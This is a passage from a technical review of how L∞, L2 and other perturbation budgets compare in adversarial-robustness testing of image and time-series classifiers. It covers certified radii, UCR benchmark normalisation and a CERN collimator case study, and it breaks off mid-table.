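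The FAB results at other budgets show roughly which L2 budget would match an L∞ budget of 8/255. The L∞-trained network's accuracy was 23.3% at that L∞ budget, 33.0% at an L2 budget of 0.75 and 21.4% at an L2 budget of 1. Interpolating between the two L2 results gives a matching budget of about 0.96. For the L2-trained network, the matching budget is about 1.19. These L2 budgets are about 31 and 38 times 8/255, close to the factors calculated from the average perturbations. Conversely, an L2 budget of 0.5 was about as hard as an L∞ budget of 4.1/255 for the L∞-trained network and 3.6/255 for the L2-trained network.

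These matches are approximate, partly because Croce and Hein measured L2 accuracy on only 500 images, compared with 1,000 for L∞. With 500 images, an accuracy near 23% has a sampling error of almost four percentage points, enough to move the matching budget by about 0.08.

### Why the MNIST budget of 0.3 has no sensible L2 equivalent

Every L2 budget that the rules derive from 0.3 on MNIST exceeds 3.03, the smallest measured distance between digits of different classes, but the network of Mądry and colleagues fails at much smaller L2 budgets. It still classified about 87% of the test digits correctly under the strongest L∞ attack that Croce and Hein ran at 0.3. In L2, the FAB attack reduced its accuracy to 65.4% at a budget of 1, 12.2% at 1.5 and 0.2% at 2. By this measure, an L2 attack needs a budget below 1 to match the strength of an L∞ attack at 0.3, but the smallest converted budget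 is 3.4, even after allowing for clipping.

These results also show that the network is less robust than earlier tests by Mądry and colleagues suggested. They had attacked it with PGD and found it fairly accurate at L2 budgets up to 4.5. At a budget of 2, PGD with 100 random restarts left its accuracy at 57.8%, but FAB fooled it on almost every image. Croce and Hein attribute the gap to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give an attack little useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby. FAB uses only the direction of the gradient, so very small gradients hinder it less. A conversion factor measured with PGD alone would have made L2 attacks on this network look far weaker than they are.

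### Do attacks in one norm stay within the other budget?

Two budgets could still be interchangeable in practice if each attack usually produced perturbations that the other budget also allowed. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) checked how often this happens by running PGD on ordinary networks. They used the small budgets common in research on provable robustness rather than 8/255 and 0.5.

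| Dataset | L∞ budget | L2 budget | L2 attacks within the L∞ budget | L∞ attacks within the L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100% | 0% |
| German traffic signs | 4/255 | 0.2 | 0.3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 16% | 0% |

The last column is unsurprising because an L∞ attack changes most values by nearly the full budget. The resulting perturbation can have an L2 length of up to 2.8 on MNIST and 0.43 on CIFAR-10, several times the L2 budgets in the table.

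An L2 attack on MNIST has to change at least 9 pixels to use its whole budget without exceeding the L∞ budget, and it always did. On the traffic signs and CIFAR-10, it has to change at least 163 of the 3,072 values. That number is the same for both datasets because the ratio between their budgets is the same, yet the attack stayed within the L∞ budget on 16% of CIFAR-10 images and almost never on the traffic signs. How the two attacks relate therefore depends on the images and the network as well as on the input dimension and the ratio of the budgets.

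These percentages describe the perturbations the attacks produced, but not whether an attack could have succeeded within both limits. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied that question in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* for attacks in the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. L1 attacks tend to make large changes to a few values. The researchers kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single value, which amounts to an extra L∞ budget.

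On ordinary networks, the attacks worked almost as well without the large changes. Shirian and colleagues tried three attacks on six combinations of network and dataset, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In all 18 cases, a cap of 32/255 or less let the attack keep at least 95% of its original success rate, with a median of 97%. They measured success on images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

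However, the attack had to apply the cap during its search. On CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded on 3.8% of images when Shirian and colleagues clipped its finished perturbations to a cap of 16/255, and on 91.9% when it searched within both limits from the start. Counting how many finished perturbations satisfy a second budget, such as the 16% for CIFAR-10, may therefore greatly understate how often an attack could succeed under both.

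Adversarially trained networks gave less consistent results. On two networks trained against L∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, one attack lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested, even 64/255. Another attack kept 95% of its success under a cap of 64/255 on the CIFAR-10 network and 4/255 on the ImageNet network. The first attack needed large changes, which fits the more concentrated L2 perturbations that Araujo and colleagues saw on their L∞-trained network. This evidence about L2 is indirect, though, because Shirian and colleagues tested only L1 attacks.

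### Matching budgets by measured strength

If the equal-strength factor varies between models, researchers can skip the formulas and choose budgets by their measured effect. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, did this for five types of attack, including L∞, L2 and image distortions that have no natural conversion to either norm. They used photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, at 224 by 224 pixels, and matched whole ranges of budgets instead of single values. They chose each range by two principles:

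- At the smallest budget, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate on ordinary images as a network trained without attacks.
- At the largest budget, the attack should greatly reduce the accuracy of trained networks or alter images enough to confuse people.

On the 0-to-255 scale, this gave budgets of 1 to 32 for L∞ and 150 to 4,800 for L2, doubling at each step. Each L2 budget is 150 times the matching L∞ budget. For images of this size, √d is 388 and the equal-volume rule gives a factor of about 188, so both rules would give larger L2 budgets than the calibration did.

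The factor of 150 is only a rough measure of equal strength. Kang and colleagues warn that different attacks may strengthen at different rates as the budget grows, so two ranges can match at the ends but not in the middle. They therefore drew only conclusions that didn't depend on how budgets within the ranges were paired. When they compared networks trained against L2 attacks with networks trained against L∞ attacks, they paired L2 budgets of 300 to 4,800 with L∞ budgets of 1 to 16, a factor of 300. The L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate under L∞ attacks and more accurate under all the other attacks. Because this held at every budget where L∞ training helped, a somewhat different pairing would probably not reverse it.

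Calibration has the advantage of using the quantity researchers care about, but the result depends on the choice of reference model. On the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested with FAB, the L2 budget matched to an L∞ budget of 8/255 would be 0.96 with one network as the reference and 1.19 with the other. An ordinary network couldn't serve as a reference at 8/255. Its accuracy was already down to 5.4% at 3/255, and once both attacks succeed on nearly every image, any larger budget appears to match.

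Calibration can also make an argument circular. If a researcher sets the budgets so that two attacks succeed equally often on a reference network, their equal success on that network is a result of the choice, not a finding. The matched budgets are informative only on other networks, where they can show that a defence resists L2 attacks relatively better than the reference network does.

### Where the √d rule gives a guarantee

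The largest-size rule overestimates the equal-strength factor on all six networks, but it is the right rule for converting certified radii. Under this rule the L2 ball contains the whole L∞ cube, so a certified L2 radius of r also guarantees an L∞ radius of r/√d. The L2 certificate alone can't guarantee a larger one, because the corners of any larger cube lie outside the ball.

On CIFAR, proving L∞ robustness at 2/255 in this way requires a certified L2 radius of 0.435, and proving it at 8/255 requires 1.739. The other conversion rules give smaller L2 budgets, which don't guarantee robustness at the full L∞ budget. For example, the equal-volume rule converts 8/255 to an L2 budget of 0.84, but a proof at that radius covers L∞ changes only up to 3.9/255.

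On MNIST, a proof in L2 would need a radius of 2.8 to cover an L∞ budget of 0.1. That is more than half the smallest L2 distance between classes, so no classifier can be robust within that radius around both of the two closest digits from different classes. A proof that works directly in L∞ doesn't have this limitation.

Guarantees are even weaker when converted in the opposite direction, from L∞ to L2. A proof of robustness within an L∞ radius of ε covers only L2 changes of length up to ε, because an L2 attacker may put the whole change into one input value. A proof at 8/255 in L∞ therefore guarantees an L2 radius of only about 0.031.

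In 2019, Croce and Hein computed proofs in both norms for the same networks, using the first 1,000 test images. Their results show how much the conversion can lose. The table gives the results for two networks trained for provable L2 robustness. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly, with a proof that no perturbation within the stated radius changes the predicted class.

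| Dataset | Certified accuracy in L2 | L∞ radius after dividing by √d | Certified accuracy from a direct L∞ proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.4% at 0.3 | 0.011 | 89.7% at 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.7% at 0.1 | 0.46/255 | 45.3% at 2/255 |

On MNIST, the direct proof covered an L∞ radius more than nine times as large as the converted one, with certified accuracy less than four percentage points lower. On CIFAR-10, it covered a radius more than four times as large. Proving L∞ robustness directly is therefore better when it is possible. Conversion is mainly useful for methods such as randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise, which produce L2 radii and work on networks too large for most direct proofs.

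The loss from conversion grows with the input dimension. A certified L2 radius of 1 guarantees an L∞ radius of 9.1/255 on MNIST and 4.6/255 on CIFAR, but only 0.66/255 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. With randomised smoothing, the certified L2 radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33. Certifying an L∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR then requires a σ of about 0.75, three-quarters of the pixel range, which would hide most of the picture. The larger image requires a σ of about 5.2.

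If someone had made the larger image by copying each CIFAR pixel into a block, a model could average the noise within each block and recover what it had lost. In a real photograph, the extra pixels carry fine detail that averaging would blur.

A second proof can recover some of the loss. Croce and Hein showed that if a classifier is linear in the region around an input and is proven robust there in both L1 and L∞, it is also robust within an L2 radius of about √(ε1 · ε∞), where ε1 is the L1 radius. A linear classifier that keeps its answer throughout two sets also keeps it at every point on a line between them, and this combined region contains a larger L2 ball than either set does. With radii of 2 in L1 and 2/255 in L∞ on CIFAR-10, the L2 radius is 0.125. The L∞ proof alone would give 0.008, and the L1 proof 0.036. The formula doesn't contain d, so this radius doesn't shrink as images get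 larger.

Croce and Hein used the result to train networks whose robustness can be proved in all three norms. On CIFAR-10, their network had a certified accuracy of 35.4% when an attacker could use any of the three budgets, while none of the ten other networks they tested exceeded 2%. But their network misclassified 47% of unaltered images, compared with 23% for an ordinary network.

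## Which budgets are used for time series, and what do they mean there?

Several studies of time-series classifiers use an L∞ budget of 0.1, a value that a 2019 study chose by rule of thumb. Most benchmark series are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so this budget lets an attacker change each value by up to a tenth of the series' standard deviation. Some benchmark datasets are scaled differently, which changes what the budget means. Benchmark series also range in length from 24 steps to more than 1,600, so the same L2 budget allows a much larger relative change to a short series than to a long one.

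### Which benchmark series are z-normalised?

Most of these studies take their data from the UCR archive, a free collection maintained at the University of California, Riverside. It grew from 16 datasets in 2002 to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, *The UCR Time Series Archive*, 2018). The datasets include heartbeats, engine noise, food spectra and household electricity use. Every series has a single channel, as stated in *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018). The companion UEA archive contains 30 datasets of series with several channels, from 2 to 1,345 according to *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024).

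Z-normalising a series means subtracting its mean from every value, then dividing by its standard deviation. The first 85 UCR datasets came already z-normalised, but some of the 43 newer ones did not, according to *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024).

Published counts of the datasets that are not normalised differ. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices* used 112 of the 128 datasets and found only two without normalisation. *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026) used a different selection of 85 and had to normalise nine. Both studies left out series with missing values or unequal lengths, so their selections must overlap heavily, which makes the two counts hard to reconcile. It is safest to calculate the mean and standard deviation of each series before applying a budget.

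Applying a budget in the wrong units can make a test meaningless. If an electricity meter's readings have a standard deviation of 500 watts, a budget of 0.1 watts allows a change of one five-thousandth of a standard deviation. If a sensor's readings have a standard deviation of 0.02 volts, a budget of 0.1 volts allows a change of five standard deviations, which is enough to replace the signal.

### The 2019 study behind the budget of 0.1

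Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) ran the first broad test in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*. The only earlier attack on time-series classifiers they knew of used a single simulated dataset. They trained a ResNet, adapted from image recognition, on each of the 85 datasets then in the archive, and attacked the test series with FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start.

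They set ε∞ to 0.1 "heuristically", following the image experiments of Goodfellow and Kurakin. But in the preprocessed CIFAR-10 data that Goodfellow and colleagues used, 0.1 was about a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth.

On average, FGSM reduced the network's accuracy by 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%. These are almost certainly percentage points, because the reductions reported for the Beef dataset, 56.7% and 66.7%, correspond to whole numbers of test series: 17 and 20 of the 30 that *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) lists for it.

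| Dataset | Steps per series | Reduction under FGSM | Reduction under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef (meat spectra) | 470 | 56.7 points | 66.7 points |
| FordA (engine noise) | 500 | 57.9 points | 70.2 points |
| SmallKitchenAppliances (electricity use) | 720 | 38.4 points | 57 points |
| Average of 85 datasets | – | 43.2 points | 56.89 points |

The altered series also reduced the accuracy of a fully convolutional network that the attack had not used, by 38.2 points with FGSM and 42.8 points with BIM.

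Both attacks reduced accuracy on every dataset except DiatomSizeReduction, where the network had learned so little from 16 training series that it was only 30% accurate before the attacks. Half of the archive's simulated datasets were among the six hardest to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that people designed these datasets with visible differences, which small changes aren't enough to hide.

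They also tried other budgets on FordA. BIM brought accuracy almost to zero as the budget grew, but FGSM became less effective at large budgets. The network cannot become more robust as the budget grows, because a larger budget still permits every smaller change. FGSM always moves every value by the full ε∞, so it can overshoot. Accuracy that rises with the budget is therefore a sign of a weak attack.

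### What 0.1 means on a z-normalised series

A z-normalised series of T steps has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its squared values average 1 and add up to T. Its L2 norm is therefore √T. A perturbation that changes every value by 0.1 has an L2 norm of 0.1√T. The ratio of the two is

‖δ‖2 / ‖x‖2 = 0.1√T / √T = 0.1,

whatever the length. An L∞ budget of 0.1 thus allows a perturbation up to 10% as long as the signal, which is a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. A budget of 0.25 allows 25%, or 12 decibels.

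On images, clipping to the valid pixel range can keep an attack below the largest L2 norm its L∞ budget allows. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) point out in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* that time series have no fixed range like the 0 to 255 of a pixel. Without clipping, FGSM with an L∞ budget of 0.1 on a series of T values reaches the maximum L2 norm of 0.1√T whenever no gradient entry is zero.

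Measured in standard deviations, the budget of 0.1 is close to CIFAR's 8/255, which is about an eighth of a standard deviation if CIFAR's standard deviation is 0.25. This similarity doesn't show that a change of that size preserves the label of a heartbeat or a spectrum.

### How the length of a series changes the test

The √d rule matches the largest permitted perturbations, so it converts an L∞ budget of 0.1 to an L2 budget of 0.1√T. The table lists this L2 budget for seven UCR datasets and shows how large an L2 budget of 1 would be relative to each signal.

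| Dataset | Steps (T) | L2 norm of the series | L2 budget matched to 0.1 | L2 budget of 1 as a share of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | 4.90 | 0.49 | 20.4% |
| DistalPhalanxTW | 80 | 8.94 | 0.89 | 11.2% |
| CBF | 128 | 11.31 | 1.13 | 8.8% |
| Coffee | 286 | 16.91 | 1.69 | 5.9% |
| FordA | 500 | 22.36 | 2.24 | 4.5% |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | 720 | 26.83 | 2.68 | 3.7% |
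| CinCECGTorso | 1,639 | 40.48 | 4.05 | 2.5% |

Using one L2 budget for the whole archive would allow a relative change eight times as large on ItalyPowerDemand as on CinCECGTorso, so an average over the archive would mix severe tests with mild ones. Setting ε2 to a fixed multiple of √T keeps the allowed relative change constant across datasets.

However, a constant relative size does not make the attacks equally effective. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that networks trained on short series were harder to fool at ε∞ = 0.1. ItalyPowerDemand, the dataset with the shortest series in the archive, was the second hardest for both attacks, and the example they examined needed a budget of at least 0.3. They explain that an attacker can add less total perturbation when there are fewer values to change.

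For example, suppose a linear classifier's weights are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and unrelated to the series. Its weighted sum for a z-normalised series of T steps is typically about σ√T in size. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, an attacker can shift that sum by 0.1 · ‖w‖1, or about 0.08σT. The ratio of this shift to the typical sum is 0.08√T, which is 0.39 for 24 steps and 1.78 for 500. The attacker can usually reverse the decision on the longer series but not on the shorter one.

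An L2 budget shifts the same classifier's total by ε2 · σ√T, so the ratio is ε2 at every length. For this classifier, a fixed L2 budget is equally damaging on all datasets, even though it is a smaller fraction of a longer signal. A tester must therefore decide whether to hold constant the relative size of the change or its expected effect. If the aim is to preserve the true label, relative size is the more natural choice.

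The length of a series also depends on its sampling rate. Each series in SmallKitchenAppliances covers 24 hours at two-minute intervals, which gives 720 steps. Hourly readings would give 24. If the extra readings mostly repeat their neighbours, they add little information that the classifier or the attacker can use. Length alone therefore can't explain all the differences between datasets, which also vary in their classes and amount of training data.

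### Does the budget apply before or after normalisation?

Many deployed systems normalise each new series before passing it to the model. A budget of 0.1 standard deviations on the raw series then does not allow the same changes as a budget of 0.1 on the normalised series.

A budget of 0.1 standard deviations permits different changes before and after normalisation, and neither set of changes contains the other. Adding 0.1 to every raw value leaves the model's input unchanged, because the program subtracts the new mean. The same shift after normalisation uses the whole budget and reaches the model. Normalisation can also enlarge a change. Suppose the values in a long series lie 0.8 standard deviations from the mean on average. If an attacker moves nearly every value 0.1 towards the mean, the standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.92. If the attacker also raises a single peak from 3 to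 3.1, dividing by 0.92 turns it into about 3.36, so the model's input changes by 0.36 at that step.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) prove that every L∞ ball around a normalised series contains inputs that no raw series could produce. Changing one value slightly is enough, because the mean and standard deviation are then no longer exactly 0 and 1.

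At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bent crystals steer stray particles into an absorber. To align a crystal, operators rotate it while two radiation monitors record beam losses. A neural network classifies windows of this two-channel recording. A program z-normalises each channel of each window and adds zeros at the start so that every window has 630 steps.

Fink and colleagues first attacked the network in the usual way, using PGD with a single L∞ budget of 0.12 on the normalised, padded input. According to the attack software, only 9.5% of 296 test windows withstood the attack. But many of the changes broke the intended limits or had no effect in the real program. When the researchers counted only valid changes that still altered the prediction, 76.7% of the windows withstood the attack. An attack designed for the whole pipeline, with limits based on the monitors' noise, left the predictions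 for 79.4% of the windows unchanged. These figures include every window whose prediction the attack couldn't change, whether or not that prediction was correct.

Both normalisation and the first attack's ability to alter the added zeros contributed to the gap. In a separate comparison, the researchers allowed changes to the zeros but kept the rest of the correct set-up, and the software reported 71.6%, against 91.9% after checking. When they instead kept the original mean and standard deviation fixed during the attack, it reported 77.7%, against 86.8% after checking.

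Normalising each series also makes proofs harder. Fink and colleagues explain that it involves computing a variance, a square root and a division from the attacked series, and verification tools often need special approximations for these operations. A proof that covers only the network's normalised input is still valid for that input, but the example of the peak shows that a certified radius of 0.1 on the normalised input doesn't cover every raw change of 0.1 standard deviations.

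### Why series with several channels need separate budgets

A recording may combine channels with very different scales. If one channel has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 0.1, using the same L∞ budget of 0.1 for both allows changes of up to 1% of a standard deviation in the first and 100% in the second. Fink and colleagues therefore multiply the budget by each channel's own standard deviation.

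Normalising every channel solves this problem for an L∞ budget, but an L2 budget needs further limits. A series with C normalised channels of length T has an L2 norm of √(C · T), so a 10% budget is 0.1√(C · T). An attacker who spends it all on one channel can change each value in that channel by 0.1√C. This is 0.3 standard deviations with nine channels, but 3.7 with 1,345 channels, the largest number in the UEA archive, which is enough to replace the channel with an unrelated signal. Giving each channel its own L2 budget of 0.1√T prevents this.

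The channels may also move together. In the CERN recordings, a fluctuation in the beam affects both monitors at once, while electronic noise affects each one separately. Fink and colleagues allowed a change of up to 0.10 standard deviations that followed the same pattern in both channels, plus an independent change of up to 0.02 in each. A plain limit of 0.12, without the shared pattern but with normalisation and padding handled correctly, reduced the share of unchanged predictions from 79.4% to 66.9%.

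Attacks on overlapping windows need a similar restriction. When a classifier examines a new window after every reading, the same reading appears in many windows. An attacker who altered each window separately could give one reading several different values, which is impossible in a real recording. Fink and colleagues therefore also searched for one consistent change to a whole recording. Within the same limits, they made the network miss the correct alignment in a run of adjacent windows, but they tried this on only one recording.

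### Later budgets and the reasons for them

Tariq and colleagues tested systems that look for anomalies in recordings from spacecraft and computer servers. They standardised the data to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and say this justified an L∞ budget of 0.1. Standardising makes 0.1 equal to a tenth of a standard deviation, but it doesn't justify choosing 0.1 over 0.05 or 0.5. The data used to compute the standard deviation also matter. If they cover a long recording, 0.1 could exceed all the normal variation in a quiet stretch, and the detector might be right to raise an alarm.

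Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, kept changes within ±0.1 on all 128 UCR datasets to make the attacks stealthy, but did not test whether people noticed them. Han also doesn't mention normalising the newer datasets, so 0.1 may not equal a tenth of a standard deviation in every dataset.

InceptionTime, a widely used network for time series, correctly classified 82.3% of Han's series when they were unaltered, 48.6% under FGSM, 45.3% under BIM and 43.7% under PGD. BIM lowered its accuracy by 37 percentage points, compared with about 57 for the ResNet in the 2019 study at the same nominal budget. The two studies used different networks, datasets and attack settings, so we can't conclude from this difference that InceptionTime is more robust than the ResNet.

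Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) chose a budget of 0.25 in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* because their attack's success rate levelled off at about that point. This is a practical way to find a budget at which an attack works well, but the result depends on the model. A more robust network would need a larger budget before success levelled off, so its test would be harder. The method also doesn't ensure that the true label stays the same.

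They set the budget to 0.25 for all seven attacks they compared, although some limit the L∞ norm and others the L2 norm. The perturbation sizes they report don't fit either limit. On a two-class heartbeat dataset, they report an L2 norm of 15.82 for FGSM. At an L∞ budget of 0.25, that would require a series of at least 4,004 steps, more than twice the length of those in CinCECGTorso. For an attack that limits the L2 norm, they report 13.43, about 54 times the stated budget. They may have summed over several series or used another scale, but they don't explain the unit. Comparisons within their results may still hold, but other researchers can't reuse 0.25 as an L2 budget with any confidence.

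Fink and colleagues give the strongest reason for their budgets. They analysed the noise in ordinary recordings and set the budgets at a cautious upper limit on plausible fluctuations. A change no larger than the instrument's own noise should rarely correspond to a different true state of the crystal. An attack within these budgets still does more damage than real noise of the same size.

They also tested half and double these budgets. The share of unchanged predictions was 87.2% at half the budget, 79.4% at the full budget and 39.2% at double. After they trained the network further on attacked examples, the figures were 91.9%, 86.2% and 57.8%. Because the share falls steeply at the double budget, an error of a factor of two in the noise measurement could make the network seem either fairly reliable or quite unreliable.

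Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) set no norm budget in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*. They trained a second neural network to alter series from 42 UCR datasets, and penalised it for failing to fool the classifier and for making large changes, measured by the L2 norm. A weight sets the balance between the two penalties. The size of the change is therefore a result of the attack, and a success rate means little unless researchers report that size with it.

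*ASAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) varies the budget from one time step to the next. The table lists this choice alongside the others.

| Study | Data | Budget | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, 2019 | 85 UCR datasets | 0.1 in L∞ | Rule of thumb, after work on images |
| Karim and colleagues, 2019 | 42 UCR datasets | None; a penalty on the L2 norm | Balances success against size |
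| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Share-trading volumes | Varies by time step, in L2 or L∞ | Time steps differ in importance |
| Tariq and colleagues, 2022 | Spacecraft and server recordings | 0.1 in L∞ | Data have a standard deviation of 1 |
| Han, 2025 | 128 UCR datasets | ±0.1 | Stealth |
| Gu and colleagues, 2025 | 3 UCR datasets | 0.25 for every attack | Success levels off |
| Fink and colleagues, 2026 | Two-channel beam-loss recordings | 0.10 shared plus 0.02 per channel, in standard deviations | Noise in ordinary recordings |

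### Budgets that vary by time step

L2 and L∞ budgets treat all positions alike. Zhang and colleagues consider this roughly reasonable for images, because an object can appear anywhere in the picture. But in a forecast, yesterday's value may matter much more than one from last month. Zhang and colleagues give each value its own scale α between 0 and 1. Under an L∞ budget, the value can change by up to α · ε∞. Under an L2 budget, the attacker divides the change in each value by that value's α before computing the norm.

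In one version, α shrinks by a constant factor with each step into the past. If the factor is 0.9, a value eleven steps before the latest can change only 31% as much. In another version, α is proportional to the size of the value and inversely proportional to the size of the loss gradient at that value, so the attacker can make the largest changes to large values to which the model is not very sensitive.

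Zhang and colleagues developed these budgets mainly to train more accurate models. They forecast trading volumes on the Tokyo stock market and searched for the ε that gave the best forecasts. With a transformer network and hourly data, the mean squared error was 0.219 under ordinary adversarial training and 0.201 under their gradient-based version. The gains were slight for an LSTM network.

A budget tuned for accurate forecasts may not be a good one for testing. The gradient-based version sets different limits on the same series for models with different gradients, so their robust accuracies aren't comparable. Scaling by the size of the value also makes little sense on a z-normalised series, because the attacker could barely change a value of 0, which is just the mean. A fixed rule based only on age avoids both problems, and researchers could compare results as long as they used the same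 rule and the same ε.

### Can people see changes within the budget?

A common objection to norm budgets for time series is that people can see changes in a series that would be hard to notice in an image. Gu and colleagues compare altering one point in a series to altering a whole row of pixels in a picture. A viewer sees the series as a line, so a sudden jump stands out.

A perturbation of a given norm is easiest to see on a smooth series. A sine wave with a standard deviation of 1 that repeats every 500 steps never changes by more than 0.018 from one step to the next. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can alternately add and subtract 0.1, which creates jumps of about 0.2, eleven times the wave's largest change. The same perturbation would be much harder to see in a recording of engine noise. Its L2 and L∞ norms are the same in both cases, because they don't depend on the series or on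 the order of the changes.

One response is to penalise roughness. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Pialla and colleagues that adds a "fused lasso" term to the attack's loss. Such a term sums the absolute differences between neighbouring values of δ. Over 500 steps, a perturbation that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 has a total of 99.8, while one that stays at −0.1 for the first half and 0.1 for the second has a total of 0.2. Both have an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.24.

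A smoothness penalty need not weaken an attack much. In Han's tests, with all three attacks limited to changes of ±0.1, InceptionTime classified 47.8% of series correctly under the smooth attack, 43.7% under PGD and 48.6% under FGSM. The smooth attack stayed within the usual limit, so its result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy at that limit. But the penalty's weight has no natural unit, and studies with different weights test different sets of changes.

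Gu and colleagues take almost the opposite approach. They argue that people notice shifts in level more easily than rapid oscillations, and they fault FGSM because its changes look like square waves. Their attack breaks each perturbation into waves, removes the slow ones (those that take more than eight steps to repeat), and scales up the rest to restore the L2 norm. It also concentrates on the segment of the series that best distinguishes the classes.

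On the heartbeat data, the frequency limit reduced the slow part of the perturbation from 5.39 to 2.41, while the attack's success rate against InceptionTime stayed at about 82.5%.

The two approaches can't both match what people notice on every series. A rapid oscillation stands out on a smooth curve but may disappear in a noisy one, and the reverse may be true of a slow shift. Gu and colleagues judged visibility from measurements and a few plots, and didn't ask people to look for the changes. Labelling studies like those on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would be harder with time series because, as Karim and colleagues observe, telling the classes apart may take an expert.

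A frequency limit also makes results harder to compare across datasets, because a cutoff of eight steps means 16 minutes in the kitchen-appliance data but eight hours in hourly readings. Scaling up the remaining waves can push individual values beyond an L∞ budget. The limit may also make some defences look stronger than they are. A model that first averages its input over eight steps would cancel waves that repeat every eight steps and greatly weaken faster ones, but it could remain vulnerable to the slow changes that the test excludes.

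Another option is to replace the norm with dynamic time warping (DTW), which measures the difference between two series after stretching or compressing them in time to make that difference as small as possible. Karim and colleagues define it as the square root of the summed squared differences along the best alignment. For two series of equal length, DTW can't exceed the L2 distance, because matching each step with the same step in the other series is a permitted alignment.

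The dynamic time warping (DTW) distance can be far smaller than the L2 distance. For example, if a flat series has one spike of height 3 and the spike moves five steps later, the L2 distance between the two versions is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, but the DTW distance is zero. A DTW budget would therefore allow small shifts in time. These often leave the meaning of a signal unchanged, but some matter, since a doctor reading a heartbeat recording may need to know exactly how far apart two peaks are.

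Gu and colleagues use DTW only to measure finished perturbations, not to limit them. Their DTW figures are about four to sixteen times as large as their L2 figures, so they must use a different formula from Karim and colleagues. Researchers who report DTW distances therefore need to state the formula and any limit on how far DTW can stretch a series. DTW also doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Tests based on half the smallest inter-class distance, such as those for the sensor dataset HAR, rely on that rule, so they aren't valid for DTW budgets.

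## What goes wrong when attacks or models are compared at unequal budgets?

An attack with a larger budget can succeed more often than a better attack with a smaller one, and a weak network can outscore a more robust one if it is tested at a smaller budget. The usual CIFAR budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 are unequal enough to cause both kinds of misleading rankings. A short calculation for a linear classifier shows how large the errors are.

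### Two perfect attacks with different success rates

Suppose a two-class linear classifier for CIFAR-sized inputs has normally distributed weights and classifies every unaltered input correctly. Its decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. Suppose also that the L2 distances from the inputs to this boundary are spread evenly from 0 to 2. If we ignore clipping, an optimal attack succeeds whenever its budget is at least the distance to the boundary.

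With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attack reaches every input at a distance of 0.5 or less, so its success rate is 0.5/2 = 25%.

For this kind of classifier, the conversion factor k is √(2 × 3,072/π) ≈ 44.2. An L∞ budget of 8/255 is therefore equivalent to an L2 budget of 44.2 × 8/255 ≈ 1.39, and the success rate is 1.39/2 ≈ 69%.

Neither attack is better, because each finds an error whenever one exists within its budget. The whole gap of 44 percentage points comes from the budgets, and a different L∞ budget can reverse it:

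| L∞ budget | Equivalent L2 budget | Success of the L∞ attack | Success of the L2 attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.35 | 17% | 25% |
| 4/255 | 0.69 | 35% | 25% |
| 8/255 | 1.39 | 69% | 25% |
| 12/255 | 2.08 | 100% | 25% |

L∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 are all common on CIFAR-10, so a researcher could make either the L2 or the L∞ attack look stronger without choosing an unusual value. Even an L∞ attack whose perturbations are twice as large as necessary would succeed on 35% of inputs at 8/255, ten percentage points more than the optimal L2 attack.

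Comparisons of models can fail in the same way. Suppose another classifier of this kind has L2 distances spread from 0 to 1, so it is half as robust. It fails on 50% of inputs at an L2 budget of 0.5, while the more robust classifier fails on 69% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Comparing these two figures makes the less robust classifier look better. At the same L2 budget of 0.5, the more robust classifier fails on only 25% of inputs.

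### The order of five CIFAR-10 networks at three budgets

Real networks can change rank even when they all face the same attack at the same budget. Risse and colleagues used PGD to attack five CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, one was trained to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case loss, and two had margin training, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The table gives each network's error under attack, with its rank in brackets.

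| Training method | L∞ 1/255 | L∞ 4/255 | L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
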